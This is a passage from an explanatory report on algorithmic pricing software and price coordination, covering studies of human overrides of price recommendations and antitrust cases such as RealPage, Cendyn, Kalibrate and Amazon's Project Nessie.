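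As with pooled rent data, bids can move together without coordination, because a program that detects low stored energy will raise the asking price for all its clients. The reform also seems to have led to bids that better served each battery's owner. In a random sample of cases, the share in which rearranging a battery's energy offers would have earned its owner at least one more dollar fell from 21.7% to 8.8%. Shared information doesn't explain why a program would forgo a sale it should be able to identify as profitable, so the conduct test matters more than the correlations.

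A shared provider can make prices move together more than independent programs would, even if it isn't trying to maximize its clients' joint profit. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) returns to Harrington's fee-seeking provider, but lets clients ignore the prices it recommends. The table applies the paper's model to the demand figures from the two-seller market at the start of this report, but with many sellers, all of whom use pricing software and follow its prices. Demand, which was 2.5 in that market, is now equally likely to be weak (2.0) or strong (3.0).

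| Who designs the software | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each seller separately | 1.25 | 1.88 | 1.56 |
| A shared provider | 1.15 | 1.98 | 1.56 |
| A cartel maximising joint profit | 1.67 | 2.50 | 2.08 |

As in Harrington's earlier model, the shared provider keeps the average price at the competitive level but makes prices swing more. When all clients raise prices together in strong demand, each loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone, so the provider can recommend a bigger increase. The swings grow as more sellers use the provider. When demand is strong, each client would prefer to charge a little less than the recommended price, and the provider prevents this by threatening to withdraw its service. The paper discloses that a defendant in a lawsuit over such software had previously retained Harrington.

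Larger price swings can cost customers money even if the average price stays the same. Suppose households use 90 units of electricity in a quiet hour and 110 in a busy one. At prices of 90 and 110 cents a unit, they pay 20,200 cents in total. At 80 and 120 cents, they pay 20,400. Eschenbaum's model of batteries gives the same result, and the swings are larger where fewer providers control the capacity.

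Whether a provider may use one client's data to set another's price also matters. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing* (Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, 2026) finds that such sharing makes prices more correlated and hurts consumers more when a common provider designs the software than when each seller designs its own. Sharing lowers total welfare, which includes the sellers' profits, if the provider designs the software, but raises it if the sellers do. Prices may become correlated even without a common provider. In the model in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), firms that train on similar data or start from similar pre-trained models make similar predictions about customers, which leaves consumers worse off.

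A provider working for a cartel might instead make prices less responsive to demand. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2025) shows that such a provider would hide some of what it knows about demand, because a seller that learned demand was unusually strong would be tempted to undercut the others. Prices would then stay the same across a range of strong-demand conditions. After the reform, Australian batteries' high-priced offers became more sensitive to scarcity in the early evening. This fits shared information better than the kind of cartel Sugaya and Wolitzky model, although the sellers in their model post prices for an identical product and don't have to decide when to use a limited store of energy.

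## How often people override pricing software

A battery owner has no time to approve a new bid every five minutes, but in apartments, hotels and online shops, somebody can usually review the software's price and reject it. That person might break coordination by charging less than the software recommends, or preserve it by accepting every recommendation. An agent that sets prices itself would remove this review, so its effect on prices depends on how people have been responding to the recommendations.

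### Acceptance of RealPage's recommendations

The best-known figure is that landlords accept 80–90% of RealPage's recommendations. Former RealPage employees told ProPublica that clients adopt as many as 90%, and Ryan Kimura, a former executive, said that property staff would typically push back on 10–20%. RealPage's *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022) gave a range of 80–95%, but this was what the company expected over time, not a measurement. Tenants suing the company alleged in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2022) that RealPage wanted landlords to accept at least 80%.

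RealPage later stated that clients using YieldStar and the newer AI Revenue Management accept recommendations for new leases less than half the time, according to Multifamily Dive. The attorney general of Washington, D.C., had claimed more than 90%.

Much of the gap comes from how acceptance is defined. According to the Justice Department's amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), RealPage counts a recommendation as accepted only if the final rent is within 1% of it. Acceptance looks much higher under a looser definition.

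| Final rent within | On a rent of $1,800 | Share of rents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the recommendation | $18 | 40–50% |
| 2.5% | $45 | nearly 60% |
| 5% | $90 | more than 85% |

Managers therefore changed many recommendations, but usually not by much. Even small changes could matter, because a manager who took 2% off every recommendation would stay within the 2.5% band but remove more than the 1.4% of rent that Calder-Wang and Kim attribute to coordination. The shares don't show whether managers usually went above or below the recommended rent.

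Anecdotes suggest that staff often wanted to go below the software's recommended rents. When construction closed the street behind some townhouses in Houston, the leasing staff wanted to offer discounts, but YieldStar recommended higher rents, and the units rented for significantly more than the staff had expected. Jeffrey Roper, one of the program's developers, told ProPublica that leasing agents had "way too much empathy". At a building near Dallas, staff challenged the program's steep increases after leasing "slowed down to a crawl", and the landlord raised rents more gradually.

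The Justice Department alleges that RealPage made its price recommendations hard to reject. A manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to justify each rejection in writing. A RealPage pricing adviser reviewed the reasons and could take a dispute to the manager's superior. Landlords could also let the program accept its own recommendations automatically, within default limits of 3% a day and 8% a week. Competitors' data would still have affected rents if a manager rejected every recommendation, because the manager chose a rent for each floor plan and the program then used that data to price individual apartments. RealPage says that customers have full discretion and that it never punishes them for declining.

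Calder-Wang and Kim's tests use the rents that landlords charged, after any overrides. If those rents reflect coordination, managers' overrides did not undo it.

### Hotel managers who leave prices alone

A high acceptance rate can also hide how seldom people act. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) covers nine European hotels over about 14 months. The hotels were mostly family-run, with around 50 rooms each, and all bought price recommendations from the same company. The data include almost 6 million daily prices and recommendations, along with about 60,000 bookings.

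When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. But these figures cover only cases in which the old price had also matched the recommendation. Across all the data, the share was about 67%. Managers changed the price of a given room and date only about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about every seven. Even after the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, managers changed the price on a given day only a little over 11% of the time. Most departures from the recommended price therefore came from neglect, which a count of accepted changes leaves out.

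When managers entered their own price, they changed it by only about 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. Garcia and colleagues infer that managers expected the program to exaggerate somewhat. The software company wants its clients to react faster, and a bigger recommended change is more likely to get a busy manager's attention. In the researchers' model, the program exaggerates changes by a factor of 1.2 on average. An agent that accepted every recommendation would change prices too much unless the company stopped exaggerating.

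The same model estimates that the managers' changes reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1–2% compared with never changing a price. Letting the program set prices directly would reduce it by 4–36%, depending on the hotel, and about 80% of the improvement would come from changing prices more often. These simulated gains come from responsive pricing. The study can't show how managers affect coordination, because Garcia and colleagues deliberately chose hotels that were not next to another client of the company.

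In theory, slow managers could push prices in either direction. A manager who takes a month to react to a rival's price cut is slow to punish it, which makes collusion harder. But if a competing hotel reprices instantly, the slow manager is like the weekly retailers in Brown and MacKay's model, where the difference in speed raises both firms' prices.

### Discounts by Zalando's staff

At Zalando, a large European fashion retailer, software sets prices unless staff override them. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) found that staff overrode about 7% of daily prices. These products brought in about 15% of revenue and 7% of profit. Staff could only lower prices, and they always proposed the same discount for a product in every country. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

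The researchers blocked overrides at random and compared the results with products whose overrides went through. Their first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. To limit the risk to the business, it included only the half of the overrides that ranked lowest in Zalando's forecasts. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65% and raised profit by 237%. The profit increase is large partly because these products had been earning little, and one half of the sample was making a loss with the discounts in place.

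The second experiment covered around 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days and blocked overrides regardless of how they ranked. For products that staff had wanted to discount, prices rose by about 14%, sales fell by 39% and revenue fell by 38%, with no significant change in profit. Blocking the better-ranked half of the overrides reduced profit, so staff had some information that the program lacked, perhaps about changing fashions.

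Blocking overrides clearly raised the prices customers paid for products that staff would have discounted, but it lowered prices very slightly across the whole shop. Huelden and colleagues believe the program made up for the missing discounts by charging a little less for other products, which is plausible because it has to meet a revenue target. The experiments were too short to show how competing retailers would respond.

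### Shared recommendations in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test coordination directly, because the researchers know the competitive price and decide what the program recommends. Hunold and Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion*, put 162 participants into markets of three sellers with an identical product. Each seller chose a whole-number price from 1, the competitive price, to 10, the monopoly price. The seller with the lowest price served all 30 simulated buyers, and sellers tied for the lowest price split them. In two of the three treatments, all sellers saw the same price recommendation before each round. They knew the recommendation was meant to raise their joint long-run profit, but not how it was chosen.

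Both programs began by recommending 10 and differed in how they responded to undercutting:

- The soft program recommended the lowest price from the previous round, then returned to 10 once all three sellers charged the same.
- The self-enforcing program recommended a price of 1 for three rounds, then returned to 10. If the other sellers follow these recommendations, no seller gains by departing from them.

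The soft program does little to deter undercutting. A seller who charges 9 while the others charge 10 earns 270 in that round instead of 100. If everyone then follows the recommendation, all three charge 9 in the next round and earn 90 each, before going back to 10. The seller has gained 170 by undercutting and lost only 10. Under the self-enforcing program, undercutting would cost the seller 90 in each of three rounds.

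Each treatment had six groups of nine participants, who switched markets within their group between games. The table shows how average prices differed between the groups.

| Recommendations | Lowest group | Median group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.62 | 4.42 | 4.94 |
| Soft punishment | 1.71 | 2.77 | 3.50 |
| Self-enforcing | 1.45 | 4.71 | 7.96 |

The soft program lowered prices significantly. The self-enforcing program had no significant effect on the average price, but it made outcomes more varied, and at least one group came close to the monopoly price. Participants who were more willing to punish unfair behaviour tended to get higher prices from the recommendations, though Hunold and Werner found this only in an exploratory analysis.

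On average, participants charged 3.55 less than the program recommended when it recommended 10, and 1.77 more when it recommended punishment. They therefore undercut more often and punished undercutting less severely than the program's collusive strategy called for.

### Choosing whether to delegate

Sellers also decide whether to use a pricing program. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) gave participants this choice in two-seller markets. The experiment had 300 participants, including a comparison group without a program. Buyers would pay up to 4, and prices of 3 or 4 were above the competitive range.

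The program had learned its strategy in simulations. It charged 4 as long as both sellers did. If either seller charged a different price, the program charged 1 until both had charged 1 in the same round, then returned to 4. Participants practised against the program and saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment. One group could let it set their prices for a whole game, while another could adopt it but override it in any round.

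Between 45% and 86% of participants adopted the program, depending on the game and the treatment. Participants who could override the program were 29 percentage points more likely to adopt it. Over five games, average market prices changed as follows.

| Treatment | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No program available | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Full delegation possible | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Program with overrides possible | 2.1 | 2.2 |

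Access to a collusive program eventually led to lower prices than having none, partly because people became quite good at coordinating without one, as the fuel retailers in Perth did. The comparison group's average of 3.1 in the last game was above the competitive range.

When both sellers delegated fully, the price was 4 in every round, as the program's rule guarantees. When both adopted the program but could override it, the price averaged about 2.5. This difference is the clearest measure of how much the person matters, although the two groups of adopters chose the program under different conditions and may not be alike. Sellers who could override the program often charged less than a recommended 4 or more than a recommended 1. Charging more than a recommended 1 prolonged the punishment, which ended only after both sellers charged 1.

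After the first game, both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of the markets with full delegation. In about half, one seller delegated and the other set prices by hand. In 44 of 127 mixed markets, the manual seller repeated a cycle of charging 3 against the program's 4, which earned 180, and then charging 1 during the program's punishment, which earned 30. The cycle earned the manual seller an average of 105 a round, less than the 120 from staying at 4, but it reduced the other seller's earnings from 120 to 15. Normann and colleagues think these manual sellers wanted to beat their opponent. A manager whose pay depends on profit has less reason to do this than a participant playing for about 19 euros.

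### Private advice with a hidden bias

People are less likely to resist a recommendation if they can't tell that it favours high prices. Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues tested this in *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025). Their 129 participants, in groups of three, chose how much to produce in each of 25 rounds. The price was 100 minus the group's total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. If all three maximised their own profit, they would make 24.75 units each and the price would be 25.75. If they maximised their joint profit, they would make 16.5 units each and the price would be 50.50.

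In one treatment, a program privately advised each participant how much to produce. The advice was the most profitable response to the others' previous output, plus some random variation. In another treatment, the program also subtracted 8.25 units from the advice without telling participants. According to the fitted model, participants with the biased advice were producing about 21.5 units each by the last round, which implies a price of about 35. The corresponding prices were about 25 with unbiased private advice and 17 with no advice.

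Comparing the two kinds of private advice with each other is fairer than comparing either with no advice, because participants without advice unexpectedly produced more and more during the experiment. Output was significantly lower with the biased advice, but the increase in profit was not statistically significant. Still, participants who received the biased advice ended up producing close to 20.6 units each. That is the only level at which everyone could follow the program's advice and receive the same advice again, because it recommends producing more whenever rivals produce less.

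### What a person gains by undercutting

The results may differ partly because sellers stood to gain different amounts by ignoring the advice. In Hunold and Werner's experiment, undercutting a shared price of 10 raised a seller's earnings for that round by 170%. In Normann and colleagues' experiment, undercutting a price of 4 raised them by 50%. With participants producing 20.6 units each, one who ignored the biased production advice would have earned only about 9% more. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether participants knew what the program was for.

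Most real products are not identical, so undercutting probably gains a seller less than it would in a market where they are. In Wu and Zeevi's two-seller market, undercutting the joint-profit price raises earnings by 7%. If renters respond to a single building's rent as Calder-Wang and Kim estimate, a landlord who corrects a rent that is 1.4% too high increases its profit by less than 0.1%. A manager who has to justify every rejected recommendation in writing would hardly bother for so small a gain. Staff who cut rents anyway probably do it out of sympathy or a habit of keeping the building full, and an agent instructed to maximise profit would have neither.

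The experiments suggest that people break coordination when they know what the program is for and can override it freely. But in the field studies, people mostly stayed near the recommendation or did not act at all, and none of these studies measured how overrides affect coordination between competitors. RealPage's records of recommended and final rents could show whether managers undercut the recommendation more often where neighbouring buildings used the same program.

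## What the enforcement cases reveal

Price data show what sellers charged but seldom how they chose their prices. Lawsuits can help show how, because authorities and courts can demand emails, software manuals and sworn testimony. But only the oldest of the main cases about pricing software ended with sellers admitting what they had done.

| Case | What the software allegedly did | Status | Proof so far |
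|---|---|---|---|
| Poster sellers, US and UK | Carried out an agreement between people | Guilty pleas and a UK decision, 2015–2016 | Sellers admitted the agreement |
| RealPage | Priced for competing landlords using their private data | Settled with the Justice Department; landlords settled with renters; nine states still suing | No trial, no admission |
| Cendyn | Recommended prices to competing hotels | Dismissed; appeal failed in August 2025 | Courts judged only the allegations |
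| Kalibrate | Helped fuel stations raise prices together | Filed in June 2026 | None |
| Amazon's Project Nessie | Predicted which price rises rivals would follow | Trial scheduled for February 2027 | None |

### Poster sellers who automated an agreement

In April 2015, David Topkins, an executive at a company that sold posters on Amazon's US marketplace, agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices with other poster sellers. The sellers' agreement ran from about September 2013 to January 2014, and Topkins wrote code that made his company's pricing software follow it. He accepted a $20,000 fine and agreed to cooperate with the Justice Department.

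The UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided a similar case in 2016. Two poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, had agreed in 2011 not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site unless another seller was cheaper. They carried this out by adjusting their repricers. GB eye reported the cartel and was not fined. Trod admitted its part, and the authority fined it £163,371. Trod also pleaded guilty in the US.

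The sellers, not their repricers, caused this coordination. If both repricers had simply undercut the cheapest offer, they would have driven prices down, like two undercutters in Musolff's model. The sellers had to agree to stop undercutting each other and then change the settings. The software made the arrangement more convenient by keeping many prices in line without anyone checking them every day, but it could not stop a cheaper third seller from starting a round of price cuts.

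### How RealPage's program used rivals' rents

Far more documents have come out about RealPage. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) includes the complaint that the department and ten states filed against the company and six landlords in January 2025. It quotes internal messages and testimony. By its account, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management (AIRM), worked out a rent for each type of apartment every night:

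1. The program picked a group of similar buildings nearby.
2. It used private records of signed leases to work out the lowest and highest rents in that group, after some smoothing.
3. It forecast how many apartments the client's building would let. If the building was off target, the program recommended a new rent.
4. If the building was on target but rents in the group had moved, the program still recommended a new rent, to keep the building's place in the range.
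5. It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, and used this to decide how big the change should be.
6. It never recommended less than the lowest rent in the group, but it could recommend more than the highest.

Step 4 would make the program partly a repricer, which RealPage's description did not suggest. When rivals' rents rise, the program raises the client's rent even if nothing has changed at the client's building. The company's claim that a building's own supply and demand matter much more could still be true if step 4 seldom determines the rent.

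Step 5 bears on whether the program maximised its clients' joint profit. According to the complaint, the program estimated how renters respond to one building's rent. A program that estimates this correctly will recommend the competitive price. But the estimate relied partly on data from competing buildings. If competing buildings' rents tended to move together, the program may have underestimated how many renters would leave a building that raised its rent alone. The software in Baek, Farias and Wu's simulations makes the same error with customers.

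The rule in step 6, which the complaint calls a hard floor and a "soft ceiling", weakens competition more directly. Suppose rents in the group run from $1,700 to $2,000, and one building has so many vacancies that it would earn the most by charging $1,650. The program will not recommend less than $1,700. If every building in the group uses the program and accepts its recommendations, no building can lower the bottom of the range, but strong demand can still raise the top.

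This floor is compatible with the 3.8% lower rents that Calder-Wang and Kim found among users of the software in 2009. A building in the middle of the range above could cut its rent by that much and still charge well above $1,700.

Another feature also worked only to raise rents. If too many leases would end in the same month the following year, the landlord would have to fill many apartments at once, so the program raised the rent for leases ending in that month to steer renters towards other dates. It did not lower the rent for leases ending in months when few others would.

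About 3 million apartments used RealPage's YieldStar or AIRM, but the company had private records for over 16 million because landlords who bought its other products agreed to share their data. Even the first client in a town could therefore benefit from detailed data on its competitors. Because much of this information was available before penetration rose, better information is a less convincing explanation for the link between penetration and rents. It remains a possible explanation, though, because each new client also made more rents respond to the same information.

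### What the quotations show

RealPage often told clients that "a rising tide raises all ships". The complaint treats this as a promise of coordinated prices, but the phrase is ambiguous. One landlord used it to explain that AIRM would move rents in step with the top and bottom of the market. Responsive pricing would also raise everyone's rents when demand is strong.

Other statements are harder to explain innocently. A RealPage vice president said that if enough landlords used the software, they would "likely move in unison versus against each other". Some landlords said they preferred their competitors to use it. A landlord who only wanted prices that respond to the market would have less reason to prefer this, because better pricing makes rivals more profitable and often tougher competitors.

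The government's use of one quotation shows why such material needs care. The Department of Justice's 2024 press release *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Algorithmic Pricing Scheme* quotes a landlord who said that using subscribers' private data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing". According to the amended complaint, the landlord was discussing a different RealPage product. The remark still shows that a client saw a legal problem with pooling data, but it is weaker evidence about the rent-setting software than the press release implies.

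### Landlords who also talked to each other

In *Apartment Pricing in the Era of AI, Algorithms, and Big Data*, a law review note on RealPage, McQuade (2025) says the concern is data that passes through the provider, rather than explicit collusion between properties. The note explains the theory behind the suits well, but the amended complaint also describes a lot of direct contact between landlords.

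In September 2020, for example, Camden's head of revenue management asked a Greystar director how much Greystar had raised rents on lease renewals. The director answered and also described Greystar's plans for the next quarter. Camden exchanged similar figures with LivCor, then raised its limit on renewal increases to match LivCor's gains. When a Cushman & Wakefield property manager in Minnesota heard that someone had refused to share information because of the law, the manager wrote to Greystar, "Price fixing laws huh? That's a new one!"

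If these accounts are true, some of the coordination that Calder-Wang and Kim attribute to shared software may have come from phone calls and emails. Their conduct test uses rents, which look the same whether a program or a manager coordinated them. They found no significant coordination between users of different programs. That is some evidence against this explanation, since landlords can phone each other whatever software they use. But managers may have talked mostly to others who used the same program. Several of the conversations in the complaint were about how to use YieldStar.

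The contacts may also help explain why the conduct test found coordination among users of LRO, the program that relied less on rivals' private data. LRO users entered information on competitors every week. Most of it could come from public websites, but the Department of Justice alleges that some landlords entered figures they got directly from competitors, and that RealPage knew and accepted this. LRO may therefore have used more private data than one would expect from its design.

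### What RealPage agreed to change

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (Department of Justice, 2025) contains no admission by RealPage and is not evidence on any question of fact. Fortune (2025) reports that the company pays no damages. The settlement's terms closely follow the alleged mechanism of price coordination.

| Allegation | What RealPage must do |
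|---|---|
| The program set one landlord's rents using rivals' current private data | Stop using other owners' private data when it calculates a rent, with narrow exceptions |
| RealPage trained its models on recent private leases | Use private data from other owners only if it is at least 12 months old and the lease has ended |
| Models could capture local conditions across competing buildings | Distinguish areas no smaller than a state, and only in existing models |
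| Recommendations had a hard floor but a soft ceiling | Let landlords allow recommendations as far below the floor as above the ceiling |
| The program came with default limits for accepting rents automatically | Make each landlord set its own limits |
| RealPage made recommendations hard to reject | Stop obstructing rejections and stop rewarding acceptance |

For a new building with too little history, RealPage can still use another owner's data, but only from a different metropolitan area, and it can't use the same data for two competing buildings. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords and hosting discussions of pricing strategy. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

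These limits work well against pooling private data but less well against other ways to coordinate. The program can still read rivals' advertised rents, discounts and vacancies, which is nearly all a repricer needs. Australian fuel stations coordinated through public prices alone, and rents rose with penetration even for LRO, which depended less on private data.

The judgment also seems to leave a gap for data about competitors that a landlord enters itself. Its definition of other owners' private data excludes anything a user types in about a competitor. RealPage can't train models on such entries or pass them to another owner, but the wording does not clearly stop the program from using them to price the building of the landlord who entered them. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the settlement, does not quite match that wording. It says that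 recommendations will use only the owner's own private data and public data.

The American Antitrust Institute (AAI, 2026) asked the Justice Department how much of this data RealPage could use and why that was consistent with the settlement's aims. The government replied to its critics that the settlement fully resolves the problem, according to *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina then approved the settlement, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reported on 19 May.

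Researchers could use the settlement to test whether private data kept rents up, because RealPage's 180-day deadline to stop using the data roughly dates the change in its program. If the data did keep rents up, rents at RealPage's clients' buildings should now fall relative to similar buildings, especially where many landlords use the program. If relative rents stay the same, either the data mattered little or public data is a good substitute. The comparison will be imperfect because the program had already stopped receiving new survey data in September 2024 and landlords had faced lawsuits since 2022.

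The department can now also inspect RealPage's code, which could show whether the program was designed to maximise its clients' joint profit.

### Money for renters, and the states' case

Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers in late 2022 and early 2023. The settlements total $359,925,000 for people who rented in buildings with RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The firms that settled deny wrongdoing, and according to the website, the court has not decided who is right. The website's list of these firms includes landlords and managers but not RealPage. The court has since approved the settlements, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026), which cites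 a filing of 15 October.

The sum is large but is weak evidence of how much renters overpaid. Before lawyers' fees, it comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments that RealPage's software covered in 2023. If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate of $25 a month is right, that would repay about three and a half months of overcharges from a seven-year period. But even a landlord that expected to win might settle to avoid a small chance of a very large bill, because US law lets successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses.

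Nine states are continuing the joint suit against RealPage: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Tennessee. RealPage argued that its deal with the Justice Department left the states nothing to sue over, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that, around the start of October, the court refused to dismiss the case.

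Oregon's attorney general said the ruling means that RealPage "has to answer for what it's done" (quoted in Nguyen, 2026, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move*). That overstates the ruling, which lets the case continue but does not decide what RealPage did.

The states have also settled with two landlords, Greystar and LivCor, for $7 million each. Washington, D.C., Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington State have their own claims. Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports that a federal judge let these five seek fines and court orders, but not damages for their residents, because the private settlements already cover those damages.

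### Las Vegas hotels that bought the same software

Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued Cendyn, a software company, and several hotels on the Strip that used its price recommendations. Like RealPage, Cendyn supplied software to competing businesses, but the alleged mechanism for coordinating prices was much weaker. The guests did not claim that Cendyn's software pooled the hotels' confidential data. The hotels had also started using the software at different times and were free to reject its recommendations.

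According to Mondaq, the guests argued that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the software and follow its prices. They also argued that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn together raised room prices. A federal court in Nevada dismissed both theories. The guests appealed both rulings but later pursued only the theory about the contracts. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them on 15 August 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic “Collusion” Theories* (2025), the guests had not alleged a causal link between the contracts and a restraint of trade. Baker McKenzie (2025) reads the ruling to mean that competitors do not break the law merely by independently adopting similar pricing tools.

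In September 2025, the guests asked the court to reconsider, and in November the hotels and software companies opposed the request, according to Law360. Inside Class Actions reports that another federal court dismissed a similar hotel case, Dai v. SAS Institute, in 2025.

The courts dismissed these cases before most of the evidence came out, based on whether the plaintiffs' account would break the law if it were true. The rulings therefore don't show that the software left room prices unchanged. Prices could have risen as more hotels adopted Cendyn's software, the way rents rose with the adoption of RealPage's, and the guests could still have lost. Nobody has published a test of whether this happened on the Strip.

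The rulings help isolate what the RealPage plaintiffs relied on. Renters' claims against RealPage survived a motion to dismiss in 2023, while the hotel guests' claims failed. The two courts differed in more than one way, but pooled private data is the most obvious difference between the alleged schemes. A provider that doesn't pool its clients' data would therefore be safer from such claims, even if its program coordinated prices in another way.

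### Kalibrate's alleged restoration feature

In June 2026, California drivers sued Kalibrate, a British supplier of fuel-pricing software, and several of its clients, including Marathon, Circle K, BP and Walmart. Together, the retailers being sued run more than 1,700 stations in the state, according to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026). The suit relies on AB 325, a new California law on pricing software that competitors share. The case is at an early stage, and everything below comes from the drivers' side.

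The drivers allege that stations give Kalibrate sensitive data on their costs and sales, and that its software uses competitors' data to keep prices high. They also allege that the software has a feature that lets a client start or join a "restoration." The complaint, quoted in Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*, defines a restoration as nearly all stations in an area raising prices by a large amount at about the same time.

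Restorations are older than this software. When BP led the weekly price jumps in Perth, it had to charge more than its rivals for a day or two until they followed. A feature that helps rivals join immediately would remove most of this cost, and it could make restorations possible where no retailer is big enough to lead. But the feature may only automate a decision that each station already made after seeing its rivals' signs. The software's logs could settle this by showing whether Kalibrate told clients about a coming increase before it was public.

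The marketing material in the suit is mixed evidence of coordination. Kalibrate warns clients that price cuts can start a "downward spiral" for everyone in the market, which is advice to consider how rivals will react. But it also gives the example of a station that sold 2.2% less fuel and earned $587 more a week. A station that had been charging too little could get that result without help from its competitors.

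The drivers also cite research in which fuel-pricing software raised prices by about 6 cents a gallon on average, and by up to 30 cents where many stations used it. The 30-cent figure is more than twice the German study's largest effect, which was 3.1 euro cents a litre, or about 12 euro cents a gallon. Neither study measures the effect of Kalibrate's software in California.

### Project Nessie

Amazon's Project Nessie worked without a shared provider or an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which sued Amazon in 2023 with a group of states, alleges that the program looked for products on which other online shops would follow an Amazon price increase, and that Amazon raised those prices and kept them high once the others had followed. The FTC puts Amazon's extra profit at more than $1 billion. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during busy periods when it expected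 more attention, such as the holiday shopping season, and switched it back on afterwards.

Wu and Zeevi's two-seller market shows why the prediction is valuable. Both sellers start at the competitive price of 1.56 and earn 2.44 per period. One raises its price to 2.08.

| What the rival does | What the first seller earns | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1.56 | 2.17 | −0.27 |
| Follows to 2.08 | 2.60 | +0.16 |

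If the seller had to keep the new price either way, the increase would be worthwhile only if the rival had at least a 63% chance of following. If the seller can instead return to the old price after one period when the rival doesn't follow, and a successful increase lasts for 30 periods, the increase is worth trying even when that chance is only about 5%. A program that knows which rivals follow, and on which products, can avoid most of the small losses from failed increases.

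Nessie works only if rivals' repricers match price increases as well as cuts, so it resembles the resetting rules on Amazon's marketplace. Like those rules, it fits Harrington's definition of collusion poorly, because Amazon does not punish a rival that keeps its price low, and the rival may not even know that Nessie exists.

Amazon gives a different account, saying that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from pushing some prices unsustainably low, that the program did not work as intended, and that Amazon scrapped it years ago. The two accounts may describe the same program, since raising a price that two price-matching retailers had driven down would fit both. They differ on whether the new price was above the competitive price. Data from the times when Amazon switched the program on and off could help answer this.

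Judge John Chun allowed the claim about Nessie to go ahead in 2024 and later scheduled a trial for February 2027.

### Why the cases are a biased sample

None of these cases concerns sellers whose programs learned separately to keep prices high, without a shared provider or an agreement between people, and no authority or plaintiff appears to have brought one that does. Nessie comes closest, but people at Amazon allegedly designed it to make use of rivals' reactions.

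This absence is weak evidence that independent learning is harmless, because a case needs documents as well as high prices. Cartel members sometimes report each other to escape a fine, as GB eye did. A shared provider has sales brochures, training material and emails to clients in one company. Two shops whose programs learned separately may have only a record of their prices.

An invented example shows how misleading the count can be. Suppose that software keeps prices too high in 100 markets.

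| Cause | Markets | Chance that documents come out | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Shared provider | 30 | 20% | 6 |
| Separate programs | 60 | 2% | About 1 |

Separate programs account for 60% of the problem here but only about a tenth of the cases. There would also be few or no cases if separate programs never kept prices high, so we can't tell from the number of cases whether they do. Studies that start from a whole market's prices, such as the German one on fuel, are better for this because they don't depend on finding an incriminating email.

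American procedure strengthens the bias because plaintiffs generally have to describe a plausible agreement before a court lets them demand a company's internal records. People who suspect coordination but have only prices to go on may never see the documents that would prove or disprove it. The RealPage suits, by contrast, began in October 2022, within days of a ProPublica investigation that quoted the company's own executives.

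Settlements then remove many of the remaining chances to learn what happened. The Department of Justice says it settled with RealPage to avoid the time, expense and uncertainty of a trial, which is reasonable for an enforcer. But at trial, RealPage's experts could have challenged the government's account of steps 4 to 6, and the court would have had to decide whether those steps raised rents. The states' suit could still lead to such a decision, unless RealPage settles that too.

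## Whether competition law reaches agents that never agree

A court could find that two sellers' agents had kept prices far above the competitive level and still find no violation of competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. The EU's Article 101 also covers "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without settling on a plan. Perkins Coie's *Recent Algorithmic Pricing Developments in the UK and the EU* reports that Linsey McCallum, acting head of the European Commission's competition department, told American lawyers in 2026 that exchanging sensitive information can be enough to establish a concerted practice. But sellers that only watch each other's public prices do not exchange sensitive information. In a 1993 case about wood pulp, the EU's Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains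 them.

### Why high prices alone are not enough

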